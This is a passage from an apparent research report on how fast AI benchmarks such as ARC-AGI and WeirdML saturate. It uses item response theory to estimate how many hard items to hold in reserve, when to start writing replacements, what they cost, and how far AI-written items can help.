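The bracketed term is 2.77 for a rise from 20% to 80%. Epoch AI's slopes are 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML, which give useful widths of about 13 and 35 index points.

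Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The estimate uses data up to 1 September 2026. The table also includes a rate of 29 points a year, which the next subsection explains.

| Yearly gain | ARC-AGI, 20% to 80% | WeirdML, 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 26 months | 70 months |
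| 14 points | 11 months | 30 months |
| 29 points | 5 months | 14 months |

At the current rate of 14 points, the results agree well with Epoch AI's estimate of one to three years. They also fit FrontierMath, where scores rose from 27% to 94% in about 13 months. If the log-odds of success rose steadily, going from 20% to 80% would take about ten months.

An adaptive test can keep measuring models past 80% because it selects the items that are still hard. Measuring up to 95% would extend ARC-AGI's 11 months to 18. But near 95%, the test depends on the few hardest items, some of which may be broken.

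A general rate may also be wrong for a particular subject. Epoch AI found the speed-up in its index and in some other measures of capability, which suggests that it isn't universal. If a tester has a year or two of results in the bank's subject, the rate calculated from them is a better guide.

### Faster progress and sudden jumps

Progress may already be faster than 14 points a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's models and concluded that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The trend line on METR's graph rises 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). The table is based on the assumption that those points are equivalent to Epoch AI's.

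Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. dprkay found that the data also fit another pattern quite well, a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If the earlier slope was half of 29 points a year, the new one would be about 24, and a benchmark like ARC-AGI would last six or seven months.

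Public scores are only weak evidence. An undated page by Globaia puts the strongest model at 174, while the strongest in Epoch AI's September table is at 162.5. A score of 174 would be near the top of Epoch AI's prediction interval of 165 to 175 for early December. But GPT-4 is at 122 on the Globaia page and 126 in the September table, so the scale has probably changed between the two.

A jump of J points shortens a bank's life by J/g years, whenever it happens. The largest step between successive records in Epoch AI's table since September 2024 was 6 points, from o1-mini to o1 in three months. At g = 14 points a year, a jump of that size shortens a bank's life by five months. It would use up nearly half of ARC-AGI's useful width but only about a sixth of WeirdML's. If the best model scored 50% on ARC-AGI, a single release that was 6 points stronger could raise the top score to almost 80%.

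Testers might not notice faster progress in time to respond. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. At the doubled rate, a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI would be about halfway through its useful life by then.

### Why steep items expire sooner

The same trade-off between sharpness and life applies to individual items. Doubling an item's discrimination a halves the range of abilities that it measures well. Its total information over the whole ability scale is simply

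$$\int a^2P(1-P)\,d\theta=a.$$

A steep item therefore provides more information in total, despite its narrower range. The table shows how far a model's ability can exceed an item's difficulty before the item provides less than 0.05 units of information.

| Discrimination a | Peak information | Distance above the item at which information falls to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.2 |
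| 4 | 4.00 | 1.4 |

If the best models gain one unit a year, the steepest item lasts about half as long as the shallowest. It also fails more abruptly, so the tester gets less warning.

A benchmark made of steep items can still have a shallow overall curve if the items vary in difficulty, and Epoch AI interprets the slope in its index this way. If every item were as steep as ARC-AGI's overall curve, a benchmark whose item difficulties had a standard deviation of about 18 index points would be about as shallow as WeirdML. The best bank therefore has steep items at many difficulty levels rather than shallow ones. The worst arrangement is a large batch of steep items all aimed at today's best model, because they will all become too easy at about the same time.

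### How many items to hold above the best model

The integral above determines the size of the reserve when items are spread evenly over the difficulty scale. With ρ items per unit of difficulty, the information at any ability well inside the bank is ρa, so reaching a target standard error SE takes $\rho=1/(a\,SE^2)$ items per unit.

Near the top of the bank, a model has items below it but few above, and at the difficulty of the hardest item only half the information remains. Keeping 90% of it requires the bank to extend 2.2/a units above the model. If the best model gains g units a year and replacements take L years to prepare, the number of items to hold above it is

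$$N=\frac{1}{a\,SE^2}\left(gL+\frac{2.2}{a}\right).$$

The table assumes a target standard error of 0.3 and nine months to prepare replacements. The last column allows for an audit that rejects 30% of the items, the share of SWE-Bench Pro tasks that OpenAI estimated to be broken.

| Discrimination | Yearly gain | Sound items above the best model | Items to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit | 33 | 47 |
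| 1 | 2 units | 41 | 59 |
| 2 | 1 unit | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 units | 14 | 21 |

Allowing for a jump of one unit requires another 11 sound items if a = 1, or 6 if a = 2. A target of 0.1 would require nine times as many items in every case.

These numbers are minimums for a bank that measures one ability. A bank will need more items if any leak or if writers miss the difficulties they aim for, as they often do. A reserve of ten items is also fragile, because every strong model will be given all of them. Keeping 30 to 60 sound items per subject seems more sensible at this precision, even where the formula allows fewer.

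### When to start writing

Work on replacement items should start when the remaining headroom falls to the gain expected during preparation, plus an allowance for one jump. If preparation takes nine months, the gain is 14 index points a year and a jump is 6 points, work should start when 16.5 points remain. The table converts this headroom into the best model's score at which writing should begin if the new items must be ready when that score reaches 80%.

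| Yearly gain | Headroom needed | Start when the best score on ARC-AGI is | Start when the best score on WeirdML is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 10.5 | 31% | 63% |
| 14 points | 16.5 | 11% | 52% |
| 29 points | 27.8 | 1% | 30% |

For a steep benchmark, this means starting work on the replacement at about the time the original comes out. Nine months is an assumption, but probably not a pessimistic one, because METR's update came more than six months after its notice and the work had presumably begun earlier. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators decide at the design stage when to revise, expand or retire a benchmark.

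### What new items cost

Hard items are expensive, and they get more expensive as models improve. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, GPQA cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. Paying for two human baselines per task is now a large expense even without the cost of writing the tasks, according to the same article.

Human baselines quickly become more expensive when an item's difficulty depends on how long it takes a person to complete. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, so tasks must take people about seven times as long each year to stay equally hard for the best models.

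Two human baselines for a 16-hour task take 32 paid hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, baselines for 33 such tasks would cost about $106,000. A year later, baselines for 33 tasks equally challenging for the newest models would cost about $740,000. Failed attempts would add to both figures. Testers should therefore audit tasks before paying anyone to complete them.

In Esposito and Zhang's economic model (*The Benchmark Ceiling*, 2026), an item loses value as the best AI models pass it, as it leaks or as developers optimise for it. They assume that the cost of writing an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because few experts can write the hardest ones. The baseline example gives one reason to believe this. They also argue that private producers will spend too little on new items, because much of the benefit goes to others. Shared funding for a protected item bank would help.

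### What AI-written items can supply

AI models could make replacing items much cheaper if they could write good evaluations. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the results and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

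This result is a good reason not to let a model design a bank's hard end unsupervised. It doesn't rule out AI-written items, because writing one item to a specification is less open-ended than designing a whole evaluation. Models can probably help most by writing variants of existing items, intermediate items that link old and new ones, and programming tasks with a planted bug. They can also test draft items by attempting them and looking for ambiguous wording or wrong answer keys.

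Some items are much easier to write than to solve, such as finding the two large primes that were multiplied to give a certain number. A model can produce any number of these puzzles, though they may measure a narrow skill. Fully synthetic benchmarks had low saturation in Akhtar and colleagues' study, but most were too recent to show whether this will last.

AI drafts save money only if enough of them pass review. If an expert needs 20 hours to write a hard item and 2 hours to review a draft, AI drafts save expert time only if more than one in ten is usable. A tester can measure that rate on a small batch first, with reviewers who don't know which drafts came from a model.
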